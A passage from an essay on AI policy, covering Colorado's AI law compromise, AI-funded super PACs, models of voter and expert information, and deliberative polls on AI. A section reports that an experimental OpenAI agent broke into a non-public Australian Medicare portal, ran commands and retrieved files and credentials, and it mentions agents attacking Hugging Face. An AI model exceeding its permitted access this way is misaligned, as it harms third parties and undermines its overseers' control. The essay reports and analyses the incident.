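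| Checks on the system | Impact assessment, risk management policy and, in some cases, annual reviews | None of these |
| What developers must tell deployers | Includes known and foreseeable risks of discrimination | Intended uses, types of training data, limitations and instructions |
| Personal data | Deployer must say what type it used | The person must ask |
| Legal services | Covered | Not covered |
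| Chance to fix a violation | None guaranteed | 60 days, unless the violation is knowing or repeated |

The advocates gave up most of what the 2024 law required companies to do before anyone was harmed. Businesses gave up little compared with that law, though they accepted a good deal more than if there had been no law. From January 1, 2027, they must tell people when they use automated systems for these decisions. If a decision goes against someone, that person can correct inaccurate data and ask for human review. The new law also covers a broader range of technology, including ordinary scoring software not marketed as AI.

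The legislature improved the deal slightly for the advocates. It cut the time to fix a violation from 90 days to 60. The framework had not restricted contracts between developers and deployers, but the law voids any term that would protect a company from liability for its own discriminatory use of a system.

### Consensus or bargain

Rodriguez, who also sponsored the replacement, called it a bill "nobody's thrilled with, but everyone can live with", according to News From The States. That sounds more like a bargain among organized parties than a consensus. TSS Colorado's *AI bill heads to governor with bipartisan backing* reports that several advocacy groups did not oppose the bill, though they said it did too little.

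The parties settled their dispute over liability, which they could divide up. They disagreed on principle about whether companies have a special duty to prevent discrimination by AI, and largely avoided that question by relying on existing law. They also left the attorney general to define what it means for a system to "materially influence" a decision, much as the legislators Sunstein describes left agencies to work out what "reasonable" rules would be.

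Bargains can be legitimate. Elected legislators approved this one by 91 votes to 7 in total, and consumers had professional advocates in the negotiations, which Olson's theory gives little reason to expect. But the Miami Herald reports that most of the fight took place outside the legislature, among interest groups, with only a few lawmakers involved. The votes show that Coloradans' elected representatives found the bargain acceptable, but not that most Coloradans would choose notices over impact assessments if someone explained both to them.

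Businesses may soon face Rawls's test of whether they would keep the agreement once they no longer needed it. On July 1 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a federal ban on deceptive business practices, proposed a policy statement suggesting that federal law may preempt even the revised act. The FTC argues that liability for discrimination could pressure developers to alter their models' outputs, which could make those outputs deceptive. If the FTC's view prevails, business groups that accepted the act could be free of much of it without renegotiating. The advocates may also try to bring back the impact assessments if they gain power. The agreement looks like a truce, but it is still worth having because it gives people a way to correct false data.

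### AI money in the 2026 elections

Much of the national fight took place through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The two main networks both had wealthy backers in the AI industry, but they disagreed about regulation.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | A light national framework in place of state laws | Stricter rules, without preemption of state laws |
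| Prominent backers | The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Candidates elected | 41 | 10 |

The spending and results come from NDTV Profit's account just after the election, and the figure for Public First's spending is the group's own. Anthropic stipulated that its donations to a nonprofit tied to Public First could not be used for elections.

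Leading the Future fits Olson's theory closely. It had received about $125.79 million by October 29, according to federal filings. The contributions listed in Truthdig's *Data Center Group Spent Millions to Influence Ohio Election* imply that all but about $0.8 million came from Andreessen Horowitz, its two founders, and Brockman and his wife. But Public First, which also got much of its money from the AI industry, spent more. That would be surprising if the industry had a single interest. Public First's success is therefore better evidence that companies disagree than that ordinary voters can organize.

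*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis of federal election records for The Intercept, found that the networks spent $50.7 million on primaries. Of this, $21.3 million went to the Democratic primary in New York's 12th district, where Alex Bores, who had written the state's law on frontier AI, lost by about four percentage points. About $8.2 million of the money spent on that race opposed him and $13.2 million supported him, according to HR NEWS.

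Bores, the first target of Leading the Future, lost, but the super PAC's money may not have been the reason. The winner had the support of the governor and the retiring congressman, as well as $10 million from another super PAC. Some observers thought Leading the Future's attacks had helped Bores by letting him run against the AI industry. The attacks also cost the group a planned $25 million gift from Brockman, who dropped it after OpenAI employees objected.

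By Sledge's count in late October, only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Campaign finance experts told him the groups had realized how unpopular AI was. Leading the Future gave another explanation, which could also be true. It said money does more in primaries, where it can make candidates known and shape their approach to AI, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

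The networks' success rates don't reveal much. Many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats and would have won anyway. Its side did badly in competitive races. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found that candidates backed by crypto and AI money combined had lost nine of the twelve such races called by the next morning. In South Carolina, two committees spent $4.8 million on Senator Darline Graham, a Republican who lost in a state Trump had won by 18 points. But Democrats won both chambers of Congress, so many of the losing Republicans might have lost regardless of their views on AI.

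Winning candidates may not do what their donors hope. Leading the Future spent over $2 million backing Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he then supported state AI regulations that the group's donors opposed. Donations can still get donors a hearing, which may be enough for a group that wants to weaken a bill. Money can also make members of Congress afraid to propose a law, an effect that counting election wins would not detect.

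### The case for one national rulebook

The companies spending money to promote preemption have a reasonable argument for it, because state rules differ. California requires businesses to let consumers opt out of automated decisions, while Colorado lets people ask for a human to review an unfavorable one. Connecticut doesn't let employers use an automated system as a defense against a discrimination claim, but its courts can consider an employer's testing for bias. An employer that uses one piece of software to screen job applicants in all three states has to make it comply with all three laws or stop using it in some of those states.

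Much of the cost of complying is the same for small and large companies. If legal work costs $500,000 a year, that is 5% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 million but 0.0005% for one that takes in $100 billion. A patchwork of state laws could therefore help the biggest developers, the opposite of what Dale wants. A national rule would also keep one strict state from setting the rules for everyone else.

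These arguments support uniform rules but not weak ones. A federal law could adopt the strictest state's protections and still spare companies from following fifty different laws. Critics suspect that a "national framework" mostly means stopping states from enforcing their own laws, and a preemption law with no federal duties would do that. Even a strong national rule would end the state experiments that Fiefia wants.

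State laws give the companies a reason to bargain over federal ones. If Congress preempted the state laws first, the companies would lose that reason and could then rely on the vetoes in Congress to prevent anything stricter. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said after the election that "AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". A preemption bill normally needs 60 votes too, and from January it will also have to get through a Democratic Congress. Each side can block the other's bill, so each has something to offer in a deal that combines a national standard with real duties for developers.

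## Unequal information about AI

Legislators need to know what AI developers are doing before they can negotiate duties for them, and they mostly depend on the developers to tell them. The voters who will judge the result usually know even less. According to premise 2 of the pessimistic argument, the people who know most about AI have a stake in the answer. If so, the public has to work out whom to believe as well as what is true.

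### Secrets, expertise and attention

Some facts about AI are secret, so a citizen can't discover them by reading more. Only a developer knows what its unreleased models can do, how often its agents broke rules during testing, and which dangers worry its own staff.

Other facts are public, but few people can interpret them. Anyone can read METR's reports, but readers need to know some statistics to understand what the wide confidence intervals imply. Legislators can hire people who know statistics. In 1995, however, Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which advised members on technical questions, and lobbyists readily offer their own experts.

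A good deal of information about AI is public and easy to follow, but most people still don't learn it. The economist Anthony Downs explained why in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957). Suppose a better AI law would be worth $1,000 to a voter, and her vote has a one in ten million chance of deciding the election. Voting for the right candidate gains her a hundredth of a cent on average, too little to justify even a minute of reading. Political scientists call choosing not to learn for this reason "rational ignorance". Olson's consumers had much the same reason for not donating $10.

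Downs's argument is weaker if the voter cares about other people. A law worth $1,000 to each of 300 million Americans is worth $300 billion, and one ten-millionth of that is $30,000. A public-spirited voter could therefore justify spending a weekend on AI policy. But the same reasoning could justify a weekend on health care and another on taxes, and she has only one vote for all three. Since almost no voters call AI the most important issue, few are likely to start with it.

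Voters can also take shortcuts. In 1988 Californians had to choose among five complicated ballot measures on insurance. The political scientist Arthur Lupia surveyed voters in Los Angeles and found that people who knew little about the measures, but knew which one the insurance industry supported, voted much like the well informed. Dale could try this by opposing whatever the AI industry wants, but the industry paid for both sides of the 2026 campaign, so he would need to know which companies backed a bill and why.

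More openness won't fix all of this. If developers published every test result, outside experts would learn a lot, but busy voters would have even more information that they don't have time to read.

### When a poorly informed majority is right

An electorate can be right more often than its individual members if their mistakes cancel out. Condorcet proved this in 1785, in what is now called the jury theorem. Suppose a question has a correct answer, such as whether licensing would reduce the risk of a catastrophe, and each voter independently has a 55% chance of getting it right. With three voters, the chance that all are right is 0.55³, or 16.6%, and the chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.55² × 0.45, or 40.8%. The majority is therefore right 57.5% of the time. With 101 voters it is right about 84% of the time, and with 1,001 about 99.9%.

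The theorem also works in reverse. If each of the 101 voters has only a 45% chance of being right, the majority has about a 16% chance of being right, and adding more voters lowers that chance further. Voters could easily fall below 50% on a question about AI, because the correct answer may surprise most people or because they may have believed a misleading chart.

The assumption that voters judge independently matters even more. Suppose some of the 101 voters repeat what they hear on one popular podcast, which is right 55% of the time, the same rate as everyone else.

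| Voters who follow the podcast | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 84% |
| 10 | 75% |
| 20 | 59% |
| 40 | 55% |

If 40 of 101 voters follow the same podcast and it is wrong, 51 of the other 61 have to be right for the majority to be right, which almost never happens. So the majority is right no more often than the podcast, even though most voters never listen to it. If the podcast were right 95% of the time, following it would be an improvement. Much of the news about AI begins with a company's announcement or a chart from METR, so people who read different newspapers can share a source without knowing it.

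Condorcet's theorem also doesn't help with questions that have no correct answer. If a million parents vote on whether schools should use cameras to watch their children, the result will show which side has more support, but the theorem gives no reason to think that side is right.

### Why people don't just take each other's word

If Ruth knows something that Dale doesn't, she could seemingly just tell him, and she might not even need to explain. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) that if two rational people start from the same probabilities, and each one's current estimate is common knowledge between them, their estimates must be equal, even if they have seen different evidence.

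Suppose Ruth and Dale both start by putting the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%. After some reading, Ruth says 30% and Dale says 5%. Dale knows that Ruth is rational and began where he did, so he concludes that she must have seen alarming evidence that he hasn't, and he raises his estimate. Ruth likewise concludes that Dale has seen reassuring evidence, and she lowers hers. From the new figures, each learns a little more about what the other has read, so they revise again, and they continue until the figures match.

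Real people have no such guarantee, first because they may not share a starting point. Nobody has observed a superintelligence, so there is no track record to start from. One person might begin with past technologies, most of which people learned to manage, and another with what happened to other species once humans arrived. Both starting points are reasonable, and Aumann's proof doesn't show that people who begin from different ones will agree. The proof also requires Ruth and Dale to reason flawlessly, and each must know the other's estimate, know that the other knows it, and so on without end. A whole country can't meet these conditions, though two colleagues talking over lunch might come close.

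People must also believe each other, which is hard when the speaker has something to gain. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much an expert with a stake in the outcome can communicate through cheap talk, meaning statements that the speaker can make without giving anything up and that the listener can't check.

Suppose a model's true risk could be anywhere from 0 to 100, with each value equally likely. The legislature wants rules as strict as the risk warrants, and the developer, which knows the risk, wants rules 10 points laxer. If the legislature believed whatever number it heard, a developer whose model had a risk of 60 would say 50. A legislature that expected this would add 10 to every number, so the developer would subtract another 10, and eventually the numbers would mean nothing. The developer can still be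 believed if it is vaguer. If it says only whether the risk is below or above 70, the legislature will set the rules at 35 or 85, the middle of each range. A developer whose model has a risk of exactly 70 wants rules at 60, which is equally far from both, so developers on either side of 70 do better by telling the truth.

Disagreement about policy therefore reduces how much a developer can credibly share about risk. A developer that wanted rules 5 points laxer could credibly report more than two levels of risk, but one that wanted them 25 points laxer could not credibly report anything about it.

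In the example, the legislature knows which way the developer leans. With AI that isn't obvious, because a company might play down danger to avoid regulation or play it up to make its product sound powerful. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's technology chief, thinks warnings about human extinction could be part of the industry's marketing, and that she said a company that considers its system very dangerous shouldn't put it on the market. A warning is more believable when the company acts on it, because doing so costs money. The Business Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* reports that OpenAI canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September because the model fell short of the company's safety standards. OpenAI thereby gave up a product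 it could have sold.

### Why silence should give bad news away

Sometimes a company can prove its claims, for instance by showing a regulator its test records. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that in this case the truth should come out even if nobody is required to reveal it.

Suppose five developers have risk scores of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, and each can either prove its score or keep it private. If all five stay silent, the public assumes that each has the average score of 30, so those with 10 and 20 do better by publishing. The public then knows that the silent developers average 40, which gives the one with 30 a reason to publish too. That raises the average of the remaining two to 45, so the one with 40 publishes. The last developer can stay silent, but the public can now infer that its score is 50.

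AI companies haven't revealed everything, because the theory's assumptions don't always hold. The theory assumes that publishing has no drawbacks, but a test result can contain trade secrets or instructions for an attack. When Anthropic redacted METR's report, the public couldn't tell whether the company was hiding bad news or protecting its research. The theory also assumes the public knows that the company has something to reveal. If a developer might not know what its agents did, its silence is less suspicious.

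The audience also has to be suspicious of silence. In laboratory games run by the economists Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin, people who had a number to report often withheld it when it was bad, and the people guessing the number didn't lower their guesses enough in response. Those guessing at least knew that a number existed, but a government can't draw conclusions from a company's silence about an incident the government never imagined.

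### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that it didn't intend to release and that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. One task was to find out how much the Australian government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. According to the company's account in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the model had difficulty finding the figure and discovered a way into the non-public side of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a data portal for the country's public health insurance. It ran commands there, retrieved internal files and wrote files of its own. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached anyone's medical records. The Business Times reported that this was the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

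Most of the dates below come from documents the Australian government gave to parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets them out in order. The breach happened on June 18 US time, which was June 19 in Australia.

| Date | Event | Days since June 18 |
|---|---|---|
| June 18 | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| August 12 at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the breach | 55 |
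| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 84 |
| September 19 | The prime minister's office finds out | 93 |
| September 24 | The public finds out | 98 |

For more than half of this time, OpenAI apparently didn't know about the breach either, so a promise of openness would not have helped. It discovered the breach only because its agents attacked another company, Hugging Face, in July, which led it to search the records of billions of earlier runs.

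OpenAI then waited at least 29 days to tell the Australians. It spent that time "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. During those days its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, but the breach didn't come up, according to Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, which cites The Guardian. Altman may not have known about it. On September 16, after sending the email but before the public knew about the breach, OpenAI published a voluntary framework for reporting misbehavior by its models, along with six reports. Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email* notes that the Medicare breach didn't appear to be among them, probably because the framework puts cases that affect outsiders on a "Slow Track". Readers could easily have assumed that the six reports were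 the full list.

The government was slow for other reasons. OpenAI had emailed an inbox for public tips that staff checked once a day, and nobody dealt with the email for almost 36 hours. Services Australia took until September 15 to confirm the vulnerability with its own testers. It rated the impact as low, and the prime minister's office did not hear about it for four more days. Officials also wanted to control when the public heard. The agency's security chief wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything "without mutual agreement". The agency had already taken the portal offline by then, so secrecy probably did little to protect it.

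OpenAI's account of the facts also changed. Its email reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, and a briefing for the minister repeated this on September 18. Ten days later, the company published an apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), which The Business Times quotes as admitting that the model had retrieved "internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics". The best excuse for OpenAI's delay is that an early report can be wrong, but Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, gave up that excuse at a parliamentary hearing in October. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), he said OpenAI had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", and he supported mandatory reporting.

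### What disclosure laws would have revealed

Some governments already require AI companies to report incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, gives frontier developers 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. For the Medicare breach, counting from August 12, the deadline would have been August 27, five days before Altman met Marles.

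However, the Medicare breach probably didn't qualify. The California law mainly covers incidents that kill or injure someone, harm from catastrophic risks, and models that deceive their developers in ways that make a catastrophe more likely. An agent that breaks into a foreign statistics portal without hurting anyone fits none of these categories. Even if the breach had qualified, California would have received the report, and the law exempts such reports from public records requests.

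The Australian government wants to close this gap. On November 10 it accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered after the breach. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reports that companies will have to tell the government immediately when their models go rogue. But the recommendation itself is only to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). If such a duty had existed in August and covered misbehavior that hurt no one, the government would have learned of the breach several weeks sooner.

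A reporting duty can also punish the wrong company. OpenAI had something to report because it searched its old records, whereas a developer that never searched would have had nothing to report. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that companies that come forward in time can expect some protection from penalties. That should help, but developers would still need a duty to look for problems. UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents* says the obligations under consideration include maintaining safety controls at every stage of a model's development, which would cover models that a company never releases.

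An outside audit might have found the underlying weakness before June. An auditor who asked how OpenAI supervised its experimental agents would have learned that they could reach the live internet and that nobody received an alert when one broke into a server. OpenAI later made changes on both points. But an auditor who sampled a few thousand runs out of billions would be very unlikely to find the breach itself. California's law only requires a developer to disclose how far it used outside evaluators, not to have an outside audit.

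An employee could have revealed the breach at any time after OpenAI's security team recorded it. California's AI law protects safety staff who report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, and the Medicare breach was far below that threshold. The state's general whistleblower law, which covers suspected crimes, might have helped an employee who told the American authorities. Even so, reporting the breach would have put her career at risk, and few people would take that risk over spending figures on a statistics website.

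The European Union (EU) can demand information from AI developers. On August 2, 2026, its AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, and it sent its first requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29. Some of the requests asked developers about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor their models after release. cash.ch names OpenAI and Anthropic among the recipients.

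By then OpenAI had a record of the Medicare breach, so an official could have learned of it by thinking to ask about every unauthorized intrusion by the company's agents. An official who asked only how OpenAI monitored its released models might have received an accurate answer that left out an internal experiment. Either answer would have gone to EU officials, who had no evident duty to pass it on to the Australian government.

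The EU's powers do address the problem of cheap talk. The EU can fine a company for false or misleading answers, so giving them can cost the company money. Mondaq adds that the AI Office can evaluate a model itself if the answers aren't good enough. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building its own secure environments for these evaluations because it doesn't want to rely on the companies' word. If regulators can test a model themselves, they no longer have to guess how much its developer distorts the truth.

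### Would better information end the dispute?

People can know the same facts about the Medicare breach and still disagree about it. Nina could point out that a model read some dull files on an outdated website. Ruth would care more that the agent kept going after the website refused it, because a more capable agent might do the same somewhere dangerous. Marles called the incident "utterly unacceptable" and its impact "relatively minor", and these two judgments are consistent.

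Experts are just as divided. In 2026 Kokotajlo and Naam still disagreed about how fast AI was advancing, though both had read far more of the evidence than most voters ever will. Experts were also divided before the latest models. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that advanced AI leads to human extinction or something similarly bad, but 38% to 51% of respondents, depending on how the question was worded, gave a chance of 10% or more.

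*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), by Josh Rosenberg and colleagues, tested whether discussion would bring people closer to agreement on how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study brought together 22 people in two groups. One group consisted of experts worried about AI, who put the chance at 20%. The other, mostly forecasters with excellent records on other subjects, put it at 0.12%. After weeks of exchanging arguments, neither group had moved much towards the other.

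The participants also looked for questions that events would answer by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best they found would be expected to narrow their twenty-point gap by about one percentage point. The study was small and its participants were chosen because they disagreed, so it can't show how the public would react. But it suggests that better evidence about the next few years wouldn't settle the long-term question. The groups seem to have had different starting points, whereas Aumann's theorem assumes a shared one.

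Among the public, more knowledge sometimes goes with more disagreement. Dan Kahan and colleagues (2012) tested the scientific knowledge and numeracy of about 1,500 American adults and asked how much risk climate change posed. People with different cultural values disagreed more about the risk if they had high scores than if they had low ones. Kahan and colleagues (2009) also gave some participants balanced information about nanotechnology, which most knew little about. Those participants split along cultural lines, whereas people who received no information did not. This is likely because people notice and remember the facts that suit them, and well-informed people have more facts to choose from.

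This doesn't happen with every subject. Caitlin Drummond and Baruch Fischhoff (2017) found that better-educated Americans were more divided by politics or religion over topics such as evolution, stem cells and climate change, but found little sign of this for genetically modified food or nanotechnology. A good explanation can even narrow an existing divide. Michael Ranney and Dav Clark (2016) found that a short account of how greenhouse gases trap heat made both liberals and conservatives more likely to accept that the climate is warming.

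Information probably helps most before people treat an issue as a test of loyalty to their side. American voters haven't reached that point on the general aims for AI, since most people in both parties want the same things. They are closer to it on the risk of extinction, which Democrats are a good deal more likely than Republicans to rate high. This is a reason to get reliable facts to the public soon, even though Ruth and Nina will still disagree after learning them. Nina might accept a danger that Ruth won't, but they would at least know that this is what divides them.

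### Leaving it to the experts

If voters have little reason to study AI and can't check what companies tell them, it might seem better to let specialists decide. Democracies already let central banks set interest rates and drug regulators decide which medicines are safe enough to sell. An AI agency could hire people who understand the tests and let them see information that is too dangerous to publish. It could also replace outdated tests without waiting for Congress, which would meet Ruth and Leon's need for someone to choose new tests as the technology changes.

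The jury theorem can support this proposal. If 101 voters each have a 55% chance of being right, one expert with a 90% chance is more likely to be right than their majority. If each voter's chance is 45%, even a mediocre expert is more likely to be right. The philosopher Jason Brennan goes further in *Against Democracy* (2016). He argues that citizens have a right not to be subject to important decisions made incompetently, and that a society might give more political power to people who know more. AI fits his argument because a voter's mistake could hurt people who never had a say.

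The simplest democratic reply is that experts on AI have no special expertise in how much risk to accept. Suppose an agency finds that a new model has a one in 10,000 chance of helping someone cause a catastrophe and would probably speed up cancer research. Specialists can check the probability, but they are no better than anyone else at judging whether faster research is worth the danger. The political scientist Robert Dahl made this objection to government by experts in *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989). Such a government needs moral judgment as well as technical skill, and there is little reason to think that people with more of one have more of the other.

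Citizens also know things that experts don't. The philosopher John Dewey wrote in *The Public and Its Problems* (1927) that a shoemaker may be the best judge of how to fix a shoe, but the person wearing it knows where it pinches. Similarly, an engineer can measure a hiring system's error rate, but an applicant it keeps rejecting may be the first to notice that it penalizes people who took time off to care for a parent.

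Experts are also subject to the problems that lead people to mistrust voters' judgment. If an agency's staff all rely on developers' data, they are like the voters who follow one podcast, and adding more staff won't help much. Many of them will have worked for the companies they regulate, or hope to. Experts' estimates also differ by a factor of more than 100 on the questions Ruth most wants them to answer.

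A better division of labor is for elected legislators to decide how much danger is acceptable and who should bear it, and for an agency to judge whether a particular model meets that standard. The agency needs the power to test models itself, or it would only be repeating what developers said. It should also publish its reasons and its staff's dissents, with dangerous details removed. Voters could then use a shortcut like the one Lupia found, by checking whether independent experts who disagree about AI still agree that the agency is doing its job.

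That leaves voters with a smaller task than learning how AI works, but they still need some information. UA.News reports that Australia plans to create an AI safety regulator. Bot Mutiny, citing The Guardian, notes that the government released the review's recommendations but not its findings, so Australians can see what the government wants the new regulator to do without seeing the evidence behind it.

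## Whether informed discussion brings people closer together

Most voters won't spend a weekend studying AI policy, so researchers pay some of them to do it and bring in experts to answer their questions. Political scientists call such a group a mini-public if its members are chosen by lot to resemble the population. Their opinions after the discussion suggest what the country might think if everyone had the same chance to learn. If those opinions also move closer together, some of the division over AI comes from a lack of information, and discussion could reduce it.

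### Deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies

The nine events that List and colleagues used to study voting cycles were deliberative polls, in which researchers survey people before and after a weekend of briefing and discussion. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method in the late 1980s. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) describes how organizers try to keep it fair. A committee of people with different views checks the briefing for balance. The organizers assign participants at random to small moderated groups and invite experts who disagree with each other to answer questions. In both surveys, participants rate specific proposals written by the organizers from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favor), and they don't have to reach agreement. Members of a citizens' assembly usually meet for longer, decide which problems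 matter most, write their own recommendations and vote on them.

Many deliberative polls also have a control group, whose members answer both surveys but don't receive a briefing or join a discussion. People can change their minds between two surveys because of the news, or because the first survey made them think. If the control group changes as much as the participants, the discussion probably wasn't the cause.

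### Meta's forum on chatbots

Meta ran the first large deliberative poll on generative AI over a weekend in October 2023, with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Behavioral Insights Team, a consultancy. Online, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed 38 proposals, and another 1,108 served as controls (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024, *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*).

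One proposal would have let chatbots use a person's past conversations without telling that person. American participants' average rating of it fell by 0.97 points on the 0-to-10 scale. But the average also fell by almost 0.4 points in the American control group, which had no discussion, so the discussion accounts for only about 0.6 points of the drop. In Brazil, the control group's average barely changed, so the discussion accounts for the whole drop of about one point.

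The table gives the share of participants in favor of this and three other proposals before and after the discussion.

| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use past conversations without telling the user | 42% → 30% | 34% → 25% | 45% → 38% | 44% → 34% |
| Use them if the user knows and can delete them | 77% → 83% | 78% → 81% | 75% → 88% | 67% → 78% |
| Design chatbots to be humanlike | 48% → 48% | 42% → 40% | 38% → 54% | 39% → 43% |
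| Let informed users have romantic relationships with chatbots | 38% → 38% | 26% → 37% | 30% → 37% | 37% → 37% |

On the first two proposals, opinion in all four countries moved the same way and ended on the same side. On humanlike chatbots, Spain moved 16 points and reached a majority, while the other countries stayed divided. German support for romantic chatbots rose by 11 points, but opposition stayed at about 50%. The gain matched a fall in the share of Germans who had no opinion or were in the middle. The discussion seems to have helped these people pick a side, but it did not bring the country closer to agreement.

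On most proposals, participants' opinions didn't change any more than the controls' did. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant on 11 proposals in Spain, 8 in Germany, 7 in Brazil and 4 in the United States. With about three dozen proposals and the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about two such results per country, so the American figure is not much higher than chance. Chang and colleagues rightly point out that it is also useful to know which opinions survive the arguments against them, but an opinion can also survive because the participant didn't pay attention to those arguments.

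The share of participants who knew what it means for a chatbot to "hallucinate" (to make things up) rose by 7 percentage points in Brazil and by 16 to 21 points in the other three countries.

Meta chose the four countries, all of which have many Meta users. The report's chapters on design and recruitment don't identify the forum's funder, presumably Meta. The agenda is more of a concern than the money, because all twelve questions were about how a chatbot should behave or what people should be able to do with one. None asked whether companies should train more powerful models, who should inspect them or what should happen to a company that breaks the rules. Participants could advise Meta on the design of its product, but not on whether it should need a license to build it.

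### Who agrees with whom

Researchers usually look for convergence by checking whether opinions have become less spread out. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, also looked at whether people had changed places with one another. Suppose Dale, Ruth, Omar and Nina rate a proposal for outside audits before a discussion that could end in either of two ways.

| | Before | After: everyone moves towards the middle | After: people change places |
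|---|---|---|---|
| Dale | 10 | 8 | 7 |
| Ruth | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| Omar | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| Nina | 2 | 4 | 5 |

Both endings have the same four scores, so the spread of opinion shrinks equally. But in the first, Dale is still the keenest and Nina the least keen, as if each had compromised a little. In the second, Omar has become the keenest and Ruth has turned against audits.

Goyal and colleagues tell these cases apart with a statistic called Kendall's tau. They take the number of pairs of people still in the same order, subtract the number whose order has reversed, and divide by the total number of pairs. The four people make six pairs. In the first ending, all six keep their order, so tau is 6/6, or 1. In the second, three keep their order and three reverse it, so tau is 0.

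In Meta's AI forum, tau was lower among participants than among controls on 41 of the 44 survey questions. Discussion therefore reshuffled people on nearly every question, but only slightly. The median tau was 0.385 for controls and 0.327 for participants, which means that roughly 31% of pairs changed order without discussion and 34% with it.

Goyal and colleagues also analyzed a larger forum on the metaverse (shared virtual worlds) that Meta held in 2022 with 6,342 participants in 32 countries. The two forums differed more in whether the variance (spread) of opinion shrank or grew.

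| | AI forum, 2023 | Metaverse forum, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Survey questions | 44 | 71 |
| Participants' opinions became more spread out | 4 questions | 28 questions |
| Controls' opinions became more spread out | 1 question | 2 questions |
| Median change in variance, participants | −9.3% | −4.0% |
| Median change in variance, controls | −5.8% | −6.8% |

The controls converged on almost every question in both forums, so answering the same survey twice seems to bring opinions slightly closer together. Participants converged on 40 of 44 questions about AI, but the controls converged on 43 of 44 without any discussion. An organizer with no control group might have concluded that discussion had produced a consensus.

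The AI forum still offers some support for the optimists. Its participants typically converged more than its controls, and variance fell by over 10% on 20 questions among participants, compared with 6 among the controls. But the changes were small. If people's ratings typically lay 3 points from the average, a 9.3% fall in variance would reduce that distance to about 2.9. On the metaverse, participants typically converged less than the controls did. So discussion doesn't produce consensus as a general rule. It brings people together on some questions and drives them apart on others, and nobody can yet predict which effect it will have on a given question about AI.

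Goyal and colleagues take the reshuffling as a sign that people reconsidered their views instead of drifting towards the middle. Careless answers would also reshuffle people, but the control group can answer carelessly too, and a weekend of study should make participants more careful, so this interpretation is plausible. If it is right, discussion could make disagreement easier to live with even where it doesn't reduce it, because people would be less likely to keep facing the same opponents. Similarly, List and colleagues found that discussion gave people a more widely shared view of the options without increasing agreement about which was best.

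### Colorado, AI agents and a Swiss assembly

Later deliberations addressed questions closer to those legislators face. In October 2025 the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab held one on Colorado's 2024 AI law, which the legislature replaced in May 2026. The topics included AI in workplaces, health care and housing, consumers' rights, and the legal duties of developers and deployers. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports that 202 people from across the country and 52 from Colorado took part, with control groups of 273 and 67.

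This deliberation could show better than the others whether ordinary people would settle the dispute that divided Colorado's interest groups. But the lab didn't report in its summary how anyone's opinion changed, so the summary isn't evidence for either side. The results would be imprecise in any case, because even a perfectly random sample of 52 people has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. A measure with 60% support among them might have only minority support in the state.

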